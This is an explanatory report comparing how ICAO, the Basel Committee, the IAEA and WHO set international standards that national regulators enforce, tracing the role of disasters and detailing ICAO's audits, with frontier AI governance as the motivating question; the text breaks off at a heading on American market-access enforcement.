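# International standards with national enforcement: aviation, banking, nuclear safety and health, and what would transfer to frontier AI

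## How do the four regimes split rule-making from enforcement?

In civil aviation, banking, nuclear safety and public health, an international body writes or agrees standards, which are rules or benchmarks that may or may not bind states in law. National regulators, such as aviation authorities and bank supervisors, apply the standards by licensing and inspecting firms and punishing those that break the rules. People who want international oversight of advanced AI often cite one of these regimes as a model, so it helps to know which jobs the international bodies do and which they leave to governments.

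### Seven functions

Regulation involves several jobs that need not be done by the same body. For example, if large airliners are to be required to carry a cockpit voice recorder, somebody first has to write that standard. A legislature or ministry then has to make it national law, because an inspector cannot fine an airline for breaking a rule that exists only in an international document. The aviation authority then licenses only the airlines that meet the rules, by giving them an operating certificate. Later, its inspectors board aircraft and check maintenance logs. If they find the recorder missing, the authority can sanction the airline by fining it, grounding the aircraft or withdrawing the certificate.

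Two more functions bring the total to five. Someone may audit the national regulator to check whether it has the laws, money and trained staff to do its work. Someone also has to respond to emergencies, which after a plane crash means searching for the wreck, closing airspace and warning other operators of the same aircraft.

Lawyers often use a coarser division. Aquilina (2024), in *Enhancing the Enforcement Powers of ICAO in Aviation Safety and Security*, uses four stages: establishing rules, transposing them into national law, monitoring and enforcing. That is enough for a study of aviation law alone, but the finer division is more useful for comparing four fields because the regimes differ a good deal in how they handle audits and emergencies.

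### Four international bodies and their national counterparts

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a United Nations agency that dates from 1944 and has 193 member countries. It adopts Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs), technical rules that form the annexes to its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention. ICAO manages more than 12,000 such rules and procedures, and a new one typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption. Its national counterparts are civil aviation authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration.

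The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS) sets standards for the soundness of banks, including how much capital they must hold. The other three bodies have states as members, but the Committee's members are its national counterparts, central banks and bank supervisors such as the Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve. *International organizations*, a page from the Polish financial supervisor (KNF), puts the membership at 45 authorities from 28 jurisdictions.

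The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and publishes safety standards. It had 181 member states in December 2025, according to ABC 17 News. In September 2026 its General Conference approved Timor-Leste as the 182nd (CCTV, *国际原子能机构批准东帝汶入会申请*, 2026), though the country still had to deposit its acceptance of the agency's statute. The IAEA's national counterparts are nuclear regulators such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation.

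The World Health Organization (WHO) is the UN agency that coordinates international health work. Its members adopt the International Health Regulations, which oblige countries to detect and report outbreaks, and national health ministries and public health agencies carry out the Regulations. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* lists 193 member states, now without the United States, but a former WHO legal counsel told Health Policy Watch, in *WHO Assembly Declines Argentina's Withdrawal*, that the UN will probably keep listing both the United States and Argentina as members. The Regulations cover slightly more states than WHO's own membership, 196 according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025).

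### Who does what

The table shows the level at which each function is carried out. "National" includes the European Union for powers its members have pooled. For example, the European Central Bank directly supervises the euro area's largest banks.

| Function | Aviation (ICAO) | Banking (Basel Committee) | Nuclear safety (IAEA) | Public health (WHO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | International; binding unless a state files a difference | International; no legal force | International; not binding on states | International; binding unless a state rejects it or enters a reservation |
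| Making it national law | National | National; members commit to a deadline | National, at each state's discretion | National |
| Licensing | National | National | National | National, where licensing applies at all |
| Inspecting | National | National | National | National |
| Sanctioning firms | National | National | National | National |
| Auditing the national regulator | International; ICAO audits its member states | International; members review one another | International; peer review at a state's request | Mixed; states report on themselves, and outside evaluation is voluntary |
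| Responding to emergencies | National; ICAO helps to coordinate | National | National; the IAEA assists | Shared; WHO declares the emergency and recommends, states act |

On licensing, inspecting and sanctioning, the answer is the same in all four regimes. (Public health fits least neatly, since the Regulations put most of their duties on governments and few on firms.)

International bodies have only limited enforcement roles in aviation and nuclear power. Under the Chicago Convention, if ICAO's Council, a governing body of 36 states, decides that an airline is defying a final ruling in a dispute between states, all member states have agreed to bar that airline from their airspace. National authorities would still enforce the ban, and it has never been used over safety rules because, as Aquilina notes, no state has ever brought a dispute over another's failure to meet the standards in the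 Convention's annexes. The IAEA sends inspectors to reactors, but they check that nobody diverts material to weapons, while national regulators decide whether the reactors are safe to run.

The legal force of the standards varies much more. A binding treaty creates obligations between states under international law, and normally each state must ratify it (consent through its own constitutional procedure) before it applies. The Pandemic Agreement that WHO's members negotiated after COVID-19 needs this kind of ratification. Aviation standards and the health regulations need no separate ratification, because states have already joined a founding treaty that lets the international body adopt further rules, which bind every member that does not opt out. According to South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, governments had until 19 July 2025 to reject the latest health amendments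 or enter reservations, and from 19 September the amendments bound every state that had done neither. In aviation, a state that does not want to follow a Standard must notify ICAO of how its own rules differ. Recommended Practices, the other half of the SARPs, carry no such duty.

A non-binding standard is one that a state can decline without breaking international law. The IAEA's nuclear safety standards are non-binding. Member states apply them at their own discretion, and they bind only the IAEA, in its own operations and when it assists countries (Madsen, *Know the IAEA Safety Standards*). Banking standards have no legal force either, but members of the Basel Committee (BCBS) commit under its *Charter* to put each standard into domestic rules by an agreed date and to undergo reviews of how well they did it.

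The top row of the table does not rank the regimes by what governments actually do. Banking has some of the weakest law of the four, yet countries outside the Basel Committee also widely adopt its standards, according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*. Adopting standards on paper does not ensure good supervision, but something other than legal obligation must be leading those governments to adopt them.

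The regimes also differ in how they audit. ICAO audits how a state oversees the safety of its own aviation industry, including its legislation, resources and staff. ICAO says it does not audit airlines or airports. It publishes aggregated results of its safety audits but shares security audit results only with other member states. The remaining regimes rely mainly on peer review, in which experts from other states assess a country's regulator, usually without any power to sanction it. Bank supervisors that join the Basel Committee must accept these reviews as a condition of membership, whereas nuclear regulators are generally reviewed at their government's request.

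These audits matter because inspectors mostly do not follow firms across borders. Under mutual recognition, one state accepts another's licence or certificate without repeating the examination. A pilot with a Kenyan licence can land a Kenyan aircraft in London without sitting a British test, as long as Kenya's requirements meet the ICAO minimum. Banking instead splits the work between regulators. A bank with its head office in Madrid and a subsidiary in Mexico City answers to a home supervisor in Spain and a host supervisor in Mexico. In both cases, one country relies on officials it did not appoint and cannot dismiss, and an outside audit is one of the few ways to find out whether they are competent.

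### Why states keep enforcement

Part of the explanation is legal power. To search an office, ground an aircraft or close a bank, an official needs authority over people and property in a territory, police to back it up and a court where the firm can appeal. International bodies have none of these. Impactpool's *ICAO*, a recruitment site's copy of the agency's self-description, says that ICAO is not a global regulator and that the rules states enforce are always their own. ICAO refers questions about whether a country complies with its standards to that country's aviation authority. The Basel Committee is even less equipped to discipline a bank, because it has no legal personality and its secretariat consists mainly of staff on loan from its members.

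Funding is also a reason to leave enforcement to national bodies. Inspection needs a large permanent staff, and international bodies depend on contributions that governments can withdraw. WHO cut almost 3,000 positions, or 22% of its staff, between January and June 2025, and KFF links the cuts to the loss of US funding. A national inspectorate can lose its budget too, but not because a foreign government withdraws its support. Even when their funding is stable, international bodies are small for the job. The IAEA has about 2,500 employees for all its work, including weapons checks, and the world has more than 415 power reactors.

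Local knowledge is harder to measure but probably matters a great deal. A good inspector speaks the language, knows the plant's history and has met the manager before. International standards leave room for that knowledge because they have to fit very different legal systems and industries. The Basel standards, for example, are minimum requirements that members may exceed. Where a country cannot copy the text literally, BCBS asks for the closest equivalent, and someone in that country has to decide what qualifies.

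Voters are another reason enforcement stays national. People can lose their savings when a bank is closed, and a town can lose its main employer when a power station is closed. Governments want officials who answer to a parliament to make such decisions, and they defend this control even where the international body can only advise. When WHO's members amended the health regulations, the German Federal Ministry of Health explained in *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* that the Director-General's emergency recommendations remain non-binding and leave national sovereignty untouched. South Centre mentions deliberate misinformation about WHO "overreach" as one of the obstacles the amendments had to overcome. An agency with enforcement powers would presumably have met far more resistance.

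International enforcement is still possible. European governments gave the European Central Bank power over banks, and many states admit IAEA weapons inspectors to their nuclear sites. Such enforcement requires either an unusual degree of political union or a danger that governments fear more than they dislike foreign inspectors. The usual arrangement, national enforcement, can leave foreigners unprotected. IAEA's *Safety standards* calls regulating safety "a national responsibility" but also says that radiation risks may cross borders. A badly run reactor can therefore harm people in the next country, who cannot vote out the government that failed to inspect it.

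Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raises the same difficulty because someone in one country can misuse a model from a second country to do harm in a third. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) makes this point and draws on aviation, nuclear power and finance to propose similar layers of industry standards, domestic regulation and international governance. Microsoft sells AI and so has an interest in how it is governed, but many people outside the industry also draw on other regimes. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers 49 proposals for new international bodies and treats coordinating national regulation and enforcing standards as separate models. Which of the seven functions could an international body perform for frontier AI, and which would work only if national governments performed them?

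## Did it take disasters to create these bodies?

Of the four bodies, only the Basel Committee was created because of a failure in the industry it deals with. Central bankers set it up after a bank failure in 1974. ICAO began without a disaster, and WHO and the IAEA were already decades old when disasters led to new rules in their fields. Governments signed nuclear treaties after Chernobyl, and WHO's members rewrote the health regulations after SARS. An international body for AI may therefore not have to wait until AI has done something terrible.

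### Chicago, 1944

On 11 September 1944 the US government sent invitations to a conference on civil aviation. In the invitation, which ICAO has put online, American officials wrote that Germany's approaching defeat would reopen large parts of Europe and Africa to air traffic, so countries urgently needed to agree on routes. Much of this was about permission, because an airline that wants to fly from New York to Cairo has to cross or land in several countries, any of which can refuse, and bargaining with them one at a time is slow. The officials also listed uniform safety standards on a long agenda that included fares and subsidies, but they didn't mention any crash.

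Delegates from 54 of the 55 invited states met in Chicago from 1 November to 7 December, according to ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Conference* and its other histories. The Soviet Union stayed away, as the newspaper article *Aviation Conference* reported that week, and did not join ICAO until 1970.

The Chicago conference met because governments wanted air services, airlines could not run them across borders without some agreement, and the end of the Second World War set a deadline. No aviation accident had frightened the public into demanding rules, which is what people usually mean when they say that regulation needs a disaster. The war was itself a disaster, though, and ICAO credits it with advancing aircraft technology and leaving a vast transport network that had to be converted to civilian use.

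### Herstatt and the missing dollars

Bankhaus Herstatt was only the 35th biggest bank in West Germany, but it traded heavily in foreign currency and lost a lot of money doing so. German supervisors withdrew its licence at 15:30 on 26 June 1974. German banks had finished for the day and New York had just opened, so the failure spread beyond West Germany.

A currency trade involves two payments, and in 1974 each went through the banking system of the country that issued the currency. Suppose a London bank has agreed to sell Herstatt 25 million Deutschmarks for $10 million. (The trade and the exchange rate are invented.) On the morning of 26 June the London bank pays the marks in Germany and cannot take them back. Herstatt has to pay the dollars from its account at a bank in New York, where it is still night. At 15:30 German time the supervisors close Herstatt, and the New York bank stops all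 payments from the account. The London bank has paid $10 million worth of marks and received nothing. It can join the other unsecured creditors, and if they recover 60 cents on the dollar, it loses $4 million.

Suppose the same trade is due a week later. The London bank still has its marks when Herstatt closes, so it only has to find another seller of dollars. If the dollar has risen by 2% in the meantime, the replacement costs about $200,000 extra. The loss is twenty times as large when the bank has already paid its marks and is due to receive the dollars a few hours later.

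*Settlement risk in foreign exchange markets and CLS Bank* (Galati, 2002) puts the real trades awaiting settlement with Herstatt at about $200 million. A bank's exposure to another can exceed its entire capital for a few hours, even if both treat the trade as routine. Bankers still call this "Herstatt risk".

The second problem was that the unpaid banks had been counting on those dollars to make their own payments. Other banks in New York did not know who was in trouble, so they held back payments until they had confirmation that money had come in. This was sensible for any one bank, but if every bank waits to be paid first, nobody gets paid. Over the next three days, the amount passing through New York's main system for such payments fell by an estimated 60%. *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* (Norman, 2015) quotes a New York Federal Reserve official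 telling fellow central bankers that the daily clearing had run until 1am on two or three days.

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up the Basel Committee at the end of the year. Other bank failures worried them besides Herstatt. The *History* published by the Bank for International Settlements, which houses the Committee, cites the collapse of Franklin National Bank in the United States, and Drach (2018), in *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution*, adds failures in Britain. The economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote a history of the Committee, says the governors were thinking mainly about Herstatt, the turmoil in currency markets after it and whether international capital flows could last.

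In this case, a disaster did lead to a new body, and quickly, within about six months. The committee also took little to set up, because the governors already met regularly in Basel, a smaller group of European supervisors was already exchanging information, and the members were officials who kept their jobs in their own countries.

The Committee did not close the gap that had caught Herstatt's trading partners. The problem was well understood by July 1974, but it took until September 2002, and years of prodding by central banks, for a group of large banks to open CLS Bank to address it. CLS settles both halves of a trade at the same moment or not at all, so in the example above the marks would not have reached Herstatt unless the dollars had gone the other way. But according to Central Banking's *More than $1.4tn of daily FX trades face Herstatt risk*, only around a third of currency trades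 fully eliminate the risk in this way.

### Chernobyl and SARS

The IAEA had a different purpose when it started work in 1957. Fischer, in *Looking back*, recalls that President Eisenhower, who proposed the agency in 1953, wanted it chiefly to reverse the nuclear arms race by drawing down American and Soviet stocks of bomb material. That plan went nowhere, and the agency settled into promotion and weapons checks, with non-binding safety advice on the side. (One could say that fear of a disaster did the work here that an actual disaster is supposed to do.)

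On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Two days later a Swedish power station detected the fallout, before the Soviet government had told anyone. The IAEA's board called a meeting of government experts. According to the IAEA, experts from 62 countries had drafted two treaties by mid-August. One requires a country to warn others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other arranges emergency help. States adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

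The two treaties that followed Chernobyl were drafted in five weeks, building on existing work. The IAEA had already written guidelines on mutual assistance and on reporting accidents in 1983 and 1984, according to a note in *International Atomic Energy Agency: Conventions on Nuclear Accidents*. Chernobyl gave governments a reason to make that advice binding.

A treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves, the *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, came in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, probably because it required more of governments. A promise to notify neighbouring countries of an accident requires very little of a government until an accident happens, whereas rules about reactors affect how it runs its power stations every day. *Chernobyl Post-Mortem*, published in the Los Angeles Times in August 1986, already expressed doubt that the agency was ready or able to clamp down on countries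 with unsafe reactors.

WHO had been trying for years to replace its health regulations when SARS, a severe respiratory disease new to medicine, appeared. The existing regulations dated from 1969 and covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's members asked for a revision in May 1995. Fidler (2005), in *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*, reports that the deadline slipped from 1998 to 1999, then to 2000, 2003 and 2004. Part of the delay came from arguments over how the new rules would fit with trade law and how to stop countries from imposing needless travel and trade bans on places with outbreaks.

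The first known SARS patient fell ill in Foshan, in southern China, on 16 November 2002. According to WHO's chronology, the agency received a report from the Chinese health ministry 87 days later, on 11 February 2003. By the end of the outbreak there had been 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths, and WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* lists 1,706 health workers among the infected. China's silence was harmful, but it did not break the health regulations, because SARS was not one of the three diseases that countries had to report. That gap was a strong argument for revising the regulations.

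Fidler calls SARS the "tipping point" in the revision of WHO's health regulations. In May 2003 WHO's members endorsed the revision and told the agency to include what it had learned from SARS, according to WHO's *Key step forward on International Health Rules* (2003). WHO released its first complete draft since 1998 in January 2004, and the members adopted the new regulations in May 2005.

He is probably right, because the work sped up after SARS. WHO had postponed the deadline four times before the outbreak, and afterwards its members went from a complete draft to adopted regulations in 16 months. The dates alone don't prove his claim, since the finished text still came a year after WHO's last pre-SARS target of May 2004.

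WHO had also changed how it worked before SARS. From 1997 it ran a network that gathered reports of outbreaks from the internet, charities and laboratories as well as from governments. Between January 1998 and March 2002 the network identified and investigated 538 outbreaks in 132 countries. Nothing in the 1969 regulations authorised this work. Fidler suggests that the network's success may even have slowed the revision of the regulations, since WHO was managing without new rules.

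### Is a disaster necessary?

Founding an international body does not require a disaster, as the Chicago Convention shows for aviation. Similarly, twenty European states founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865 because they wanted telegrams to cross borders. Aviation and telegraphy barely work without agreement between countries. A bank or a reactor can run for years without any international standard, so in those fields it may well take a scare to get governments interested.

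Public health falls somewhere in between. Repeated cholera epidemics in Europe after 1830 helped bring governments to the first international health conference in 1851, but so did uncoordinated national quarantines, which delayed ships and cost merchants money. Governments did not adopt a treaty until 1892, despite further epidemics in the meantime, which suggests that disasters alone were not enough.

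Disasters have a better record at redirecting a body that already exists. Chernobyl moved the IAEA towards reactor safety without anyone having to found a new agency. They also help to finish a text that has got stuck, which is mostly what SARS did. Three later cases fit this pattern:

- After the 2008 financial crisis, the existing Basel Committee agreed tougher standards by December 2010, about two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed (BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* tells the story).
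- After the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011, members of the nuclear safety convention could not agree on a Swiss proposal to strengthen it, and in 2015 they settled for a non-binding declaration.
- COVID-19 killed millions of people, and WHO's members amended the health regulations in 2024 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025. They left WHO in charge of both.

A list of disasters that led to reform, like this one, cannot show whether reform requires a disaster, because it leaves out reforms that happened without one. Examples include the Chicago conference and the Basel Committee's second set of capital rules, which it developed between 1999 and 2004 without a particular crisis prompting it. The list also leaves out disasters after which little changed, and those are needed to judge how reliably disasters lead to reform.

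Some disasters did not lead to new international rules. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 transformed American nuclear regulation but produced no treaty. The most striking example is AIDS, which had killed millions by 2002 and was already among the worst epidemics in history. Health officials considered adding it to the list of diseases that countries had to report, but decided against it, partly because countries were ignoring the reporting duties they already had. The regulations stayed as they were until SARS, which killed 774 people, prompted their revision.

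SARS helped bring about new international health rules and AIDS did not, even though AIDS killed far more people. SARS spread fast and disrupted travel and business in rich cities within weeks. *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity*, a review of the ten years after the outbreak, says that it "contributed to the urgency to finish the revision" of the International Health Regulations. That revision was already under way when SARS arrived, which was not the case when AIDS appeared in 1981.

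Timing can also make a failure look like the cause of a rule when it may not have been. Banks fail so often that almost any new banking rule will follow some failure by a few years. Galati lists four more episodes between 1990 and 1995 in which trouble at a bank or financial firm, or fear of it, upset currency settlement. The central banks' big push on the problem came in 1996. One could credit it to any of these episodes, to Herstatt, or to the central banks' own 1995 survey, which found that banks were often exposed for days at a time.

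### Rules written in a hurry

American legal scholars have long argued about laws that legislators pass right after a crisis. Roberta Romano of Yale thinks these laws tend to be bad, because legislators have to act before anyone knows what went wrong and so adopt proposals that already existed. She also thinks the laws are very hard to repeal, so she would make them expire unless legislators vote to renew them. John Coffee of Columbia thinks the realistic alternative is usually no reform at all, because in quiet times the industry lobbies hard while the public pays no attention. He would accept an imperfect law while there is enough support to pass it.

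Both were writing mainly about American finance, but the Herstatt affair contains a good example for Romano. On 1 July 1974, five days after the bank closed, the New York Clearing House, an association of the city's large banks, let its members recall international payments until the following morning. This kept money moving in New York, and banks there recalled only two or three payments a day. But a bank in London that had received dollars now had to wait until the next day to be sure of keeping them. Norman found that some continental banks began sending sterling payments on the condition that their dollars arrived, and that London's clearing banks refused these conditional payments. The clearing banks' chairman asked the New York Clearing House to drop the rule at once, and a week later the Dutch bankers' association asked it to reconsider. It is hard to say how much harm the rule did,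 because Herstatt's closure had already frightened banks. Schroders, a London merchant bank, blamed Herstatt when it complained that finding a six-month deposit took half a day instead of five minutes.

The health regulations show how extra time can improve a standard. In its 1998 draft, WHO proposed that countries report syndromes, such as acute respiratory illness, instead of named diseases. It then tested the idea in several countries. The trials ran late, which was one cause of the missed deadlines, and in 2001 WHO concluded that the approach did not work as a regulation. Countries had trouble reporting syndromes, and nobody could tell from a syndrome which control measures to apply. If SARS had struck in 1998, WHO's members might well have adopted that draft.

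But rules written slowly can be bad too. The Basel Committee spent almost six years on its second set of capital rules and consulted banks, supervisors and outside observers at length. Three years after it published them, a financial crisis began while banks had too much debt and too little ready cash. The Committee had to start strengthening the framework when some countries had hardly begun to use it.

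The best argument for acting quickly is the nuclear notification treaty, which experts drafted in five weeks and which remains in force forty years later. It took effect a month after its adoption and now has 136 parties, according to OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Romano would object to off-the-shelf laws, but this treaty drew on guidelines that the IAEA had prepared for exactly this kind of accident. The number of parties does not prove that the next government to have a reactor accident will notify others.

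## How does aviation turn international standards into national law?

An ICAO standard, which can take two years to agree, affects aircraft only after a national authority writes it into its own rules and checks that airlines obey them. The Chicago Convention makes countries accept each other's certificates, so every country has a reason to care how well the others adopt and enforce the standards.

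### From proposal to cockpit

Suppose accident investigators decide that large airliners need a better device to warn pilots about ice on the wings. Someone must first propose this to ICAO's Council or to one of its committees or expert panels. If that body agrees, the proposal usually goes to the Air Navigation Commission, according to Poland's Civil Aviation Authority. The Commission, which had 19 technical experts in May 2026, looks after 17 of the Convention's 19 annexes.

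An expert group drafts the text and settles details that manufacturers and airlines will argue about, such as which aircraft need the device and how many false alarms pilots can tolerate. The Commission reviews the draft, sends it to governments and industry for comment, revises it and recommends a final version to the Council. The recommendation includes an impact assessment and a plan for introducing the standard, according to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*. The Commission normally meets for three nine-week sessions a year, according to *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels* by IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation, so a draft that misses one session has to wait for the next.

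The Council then votes on the standard, which needs a two-thirds majority under Article 90 of the Convention (*Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 1944, reproduced by PacLII). The Council grew from 36 to 40 members in November 2026 (Gibertini, 2026, *ICAO Hosts Air Transport Conference, Elects New Council Members*), so a standard now needs 27 votes instead of 24.

After the vote, all 193 member states have at least three months to object. The standard fails only if a majority of them, 97 states, register disapproval, so a government that does not respond in effect helps it pass. The standard normally becomes "effective" four months after the Council session ends, according to Imibo's *ICAO Amendment Process*. "Effective" here means that the time for objections has run out, and airlines do not have to do anything yet. States have to follow the standard from a later "applicable" date.

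The wait between those dates can be long. ICAO has changed its rules on accident investigation to give investigators immediate and unrestricted access to evidence. The new rules apply only from 23 November 2028, which gives countries time to change their laws, according to The Tribune's *Global aviation body tightens rules for independent probes*. In 2025 ICAO also consulted states on making air traffic flow management compulsory, which means spacing out flights so that they do not overload controllers or airports. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* gives a target date of November 2030. ICAO's usual two years cover only the time up to the Council's vote, so a standard can take more than five years from proposal to taking effect.

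National governments do the rest of the work. If Kenya wants its airlines to carry the ice detector, it needs an aviation law that lets inspectors enter aircraft and premises and see records. The Kenyan authority then uses that law to write a regulation that sets a deadline for carrying the detector. An airline buys the device, fits it, rewrites its manuals and trains its pilots. An inspector can check the installation records and watch a crew respond to a test warning. If the airline misses the deadline, Kenyan officials can penalise it.

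### The right to opt out

Article 37 of the Convention commits states to work together towards the "highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their aviation rules. It also gives ICAO the job of adopting standards and lists the subjects they should cover, from airworthiness to crew licensing. Article 54 requires the Council to adopt these standards and to call them annexes to the Convention "for convenience". This keeps the annexes formally outside the treaty, so changes to them need no separate ratification.

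Article 38 contains the right to opt out. A state can depart from a standard because it finds compliance impracticable, or simply because it thinks a different rule is necessary. It must notify ICAO of the difference immediately. When the Council amends an existing standard, a state that does not change its own rules has 60 days from adoption to give notice or explain what it plans to do. The Council passes this on to every other state. Nobody has to approve the difference, and a state can file one because its own rule is stricter. (Flights over the high seas are an exception. ICAO's rules of the air apply there, and no state can substitute its own.)

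Using this loophole can limit where a country's airlines fly. A government in a hot country might decide that ice detectors are a waste of money and file a difference. Its airlines could then fly at home without the device, but other countries would no longer have to accept those aircraft as airworthy, because the duty to recognise foreign certificates covers only those that meet the minimum standards. An airline that flies abroad would therefore probably want its government to adopt the standard. Some governments neither follow a standard nor file a difference, which makes the loophole wider in practice than on paper.

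### Relying on other countries' inspectors

Article 33 of the Chicago Convention creates the duty to recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences that an aircraft's country of registration has issued or validated. Without this rule, an airline flying to ten countries might need ten sets of approvals for the same aircraft and pilots.

The rule also means that Londoners depend on inspectors in Nairobi. British officials can board a Kenyan aircraft at Heathrow, check its certificates and spot a worn tyre. In an hour at the gate, they cannot tell whether the pilot's examiner was competent or whether a mechanic did the work he signed for last month. To judge that, they would need to know whether the Kenyan authority does its job. Every state on an airline's route, and everyone living under the flight path, has the same interest in whether the airline's home authority does its job.

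More than one country is often responsible for the same aircraft. Suppose a Kenyan airline leases a Brazilian-designed jet that stays registered in Ireland. Brazil, the state of design, approves the aircraft type and must tell other countries about defects that need fixing. Ireland, the state of registry, certifies that this particular jet is fit to fly and issues or validates the crew's licences. Kenya, the state of the operator, certifies the airline and supervises how it trains its crews, arranges maintenance and runs its flights.

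In this case, Irish officials are responsible for the condition of a jet that may never land in Ireland. Governments addressed this problem by adding Article 83 *bis*, in force since 1997, to ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2006). The article lets Ireland transfer some or all of its duties for a leased aircraft to Kenya by agreement. Other states that have accepted the article must respect the transfer once notified. The transfer gives the duties to officials closer to the aircraft, but it helps only if Kenya has enough inspectors to carry them out.

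No similar arrangement shares the work of the state of design among countries. Only a few countries design large airliners, and everyone who buys one relies on the judgment of the regulator in the country that designed it, as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes later showed.

### How ICAO audits a government

ICAO started its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999, when fatal accidents had been rising and traffic was expected to keep growing. Its auditors assess eight "critical elements" of a state's oversight. The table gives the average score for each element across 159 of the 193 member states, using figures from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

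| Critical element | 2014 (%) | End of 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| An aviation authority with clear functions, staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Technical guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Continuing surveillance of licence and certificate holders | 58.6 | 63.1 |
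| Resolving safety problems, including enforcement | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The auditors work through a standard list of questions, which had 790 in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. A state can skip questions that do not apply to it, such as those about designing aircraft if it has no aircraft manufacturers. If the auditors do not get enough evidence that the state meets a requirement, they mark the question "not satisfactory" and issue a finding. The state's overall score, which ICAO calls "effective implementation", is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers.

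Every question counts equally, so a gap in training records can lower a state's score as much as a failure to follow up a dangerous defect. ICAO partly corrects for this by calculating a separate score for priority questions, those with a significant bearing on operational safety. A state can do badly on these despite a respectable overall score.

ICAO closes a finding once it has verified evidence that the state fixed the problem. It can check new laws and written procedures from its headquarters in Montreal, but other corrections require a visit. In 2025 ICAO identified 2,862 findings and closed 985, according to Peytchev, Weiss and colleagues (2026) in *USOAP Insight*, the programme's newsletter.

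### Good laws, weaker enforcement

ICAO announced in July 2026 that the global average had reached 69% in 2025. That is up from 62.5% in 2014, a rise of less than one percentage point a year.

Most of the progress has been in preparing to regulate. The first five elements in the table, which cover laws, organisation, staff and guidance, rose by 9.6 points on average between 2014 and 2024. The three that involve dealing with airlines and pilots rose by 2 to 4.6 points. Resolving safety problems had the second-lowest score in 2014 and the lowest by 2024.

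Regional figures show the same pattern more clearly. At the end of 2024, states in ICAO's European and North Atlantic region and those in Western and Central Africa scored similarly on ICAO's measure of their aviation laws, averaging 84.5% and 82.6%. For resolving safety problems, however, the European average was 70.5% and the African one was 35.7%. A government can copy a good aviation law from its neighbour, but it has to hire and train its own inspectors and keep airlines from hiring them away. ICAO's standards require states to have enough qualified staff, but ICAO only recommends paying them well enough to stay.

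Countries can score well even in regions with weak averages. Nigeria, in Western and Central Africa, raised its score from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026 by working through its findings, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. South Africa got a preliminary 95.12% in the same month, which Nagiah, Geldenhuys and Laher rank eighth in the world. In the wealthier region that covers North America, Central America and the Caribbean, average scores fell on five of the eight elements between 2014 and 2024.

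Many of the scores are also old. ICAO carried out 15 audits in 2025, and at that rate it would take almost 13 years to audit every member once. It updates some scores between audits through smaller checks, but a state's score may still date from before its authority lost its best inspectors or hired better ones. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took over managing ICAO's monitoring work in 2026, told *USOAP Insight* that there was a clear need to explore time limits on old results. ICAO has not decided whether to introduce them.

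### Urgent problems and publicity

When auditors find a deficiency that poses an immediate risk to civil aviation, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern" rather than wait for the state to work through its list of corrections. For example, an authority might be letting airlines carry passengers without ever having checked that they meet the minimum requirements. A low score, by contrast, may reflect hundreds of small gaps. ICAO identified one new significant safety concern in 2025.

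ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* lets the public look up a state's results by technical area and compare them with the global average. A significant safety concern is about the government's oversight and, according to a note there, does not necessarily indicate a deficiency in a particular airline or aircraft. A careful airline can come from a country with a poor regulator, though foreigners then have less reason to trust the certificates that regulator issues.

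Publishing scores lets governments advertise good results, which may encourage some of them to improve. Fiji's aviation authority announced in January 2026 that its score of 76.25% was above both the global average and the Asia-Pacific average of 66.6%, according to FBC News' *Fiji tops global aviation safety* (2026). The effect of publicity by itself is less clear. Nigeria raised its score by correcting many findings in under three years, but embarrassment over the published score may not have been the reason. Few passengers look up a regulator's score before booking a flight. Foreign aviation authorities are a more important audience because they can restrict the airlines of a country with poor oversight.

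### What ICAO cannot do

ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, fine an airline or suspend a pilot's licence. If its auditors discover that an authority has been certifying airlines without inspecting them, ICAO can issue findings, publish a significant safety concern, and help the government write better procedures or train inspectors. But only the authority that issued an airline's certificate can revoke it.

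ICAO has a little more power over governments. Article 54 requires the Council to report breaches of the Convention to all member states. If a government does not act within a reasonable time after a warning, the Council must also report the case to the Assembly, where every member has a seat. The Assembly must suspend the voting rights of a state that is in default under the Convention's rules on disputes, but only if another state has brought a dispute. Suspension would not stop the state's airlines from flying. If an airline's home authority will not act, another country has to refuse the airline entry, as the United States and the European Union sometimes do.

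## How do the United States and the EU use market access to enforce aviation standards?

Most airlines with international ambitions want to fly to the United States or Europe, so American and European officials have leverage over foreign governments that ICAO lacks. If a country's aviation authority falls short of ICAO's standards, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stops that country's airlines from adding American routes. The EU goes further and bans airlines outright, sometimes every airline a country has licensed. Both practices are market-access enforcement, which means barring firms from a market, or limiting their access to it, when their home state fails an international standard.

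### The American rating

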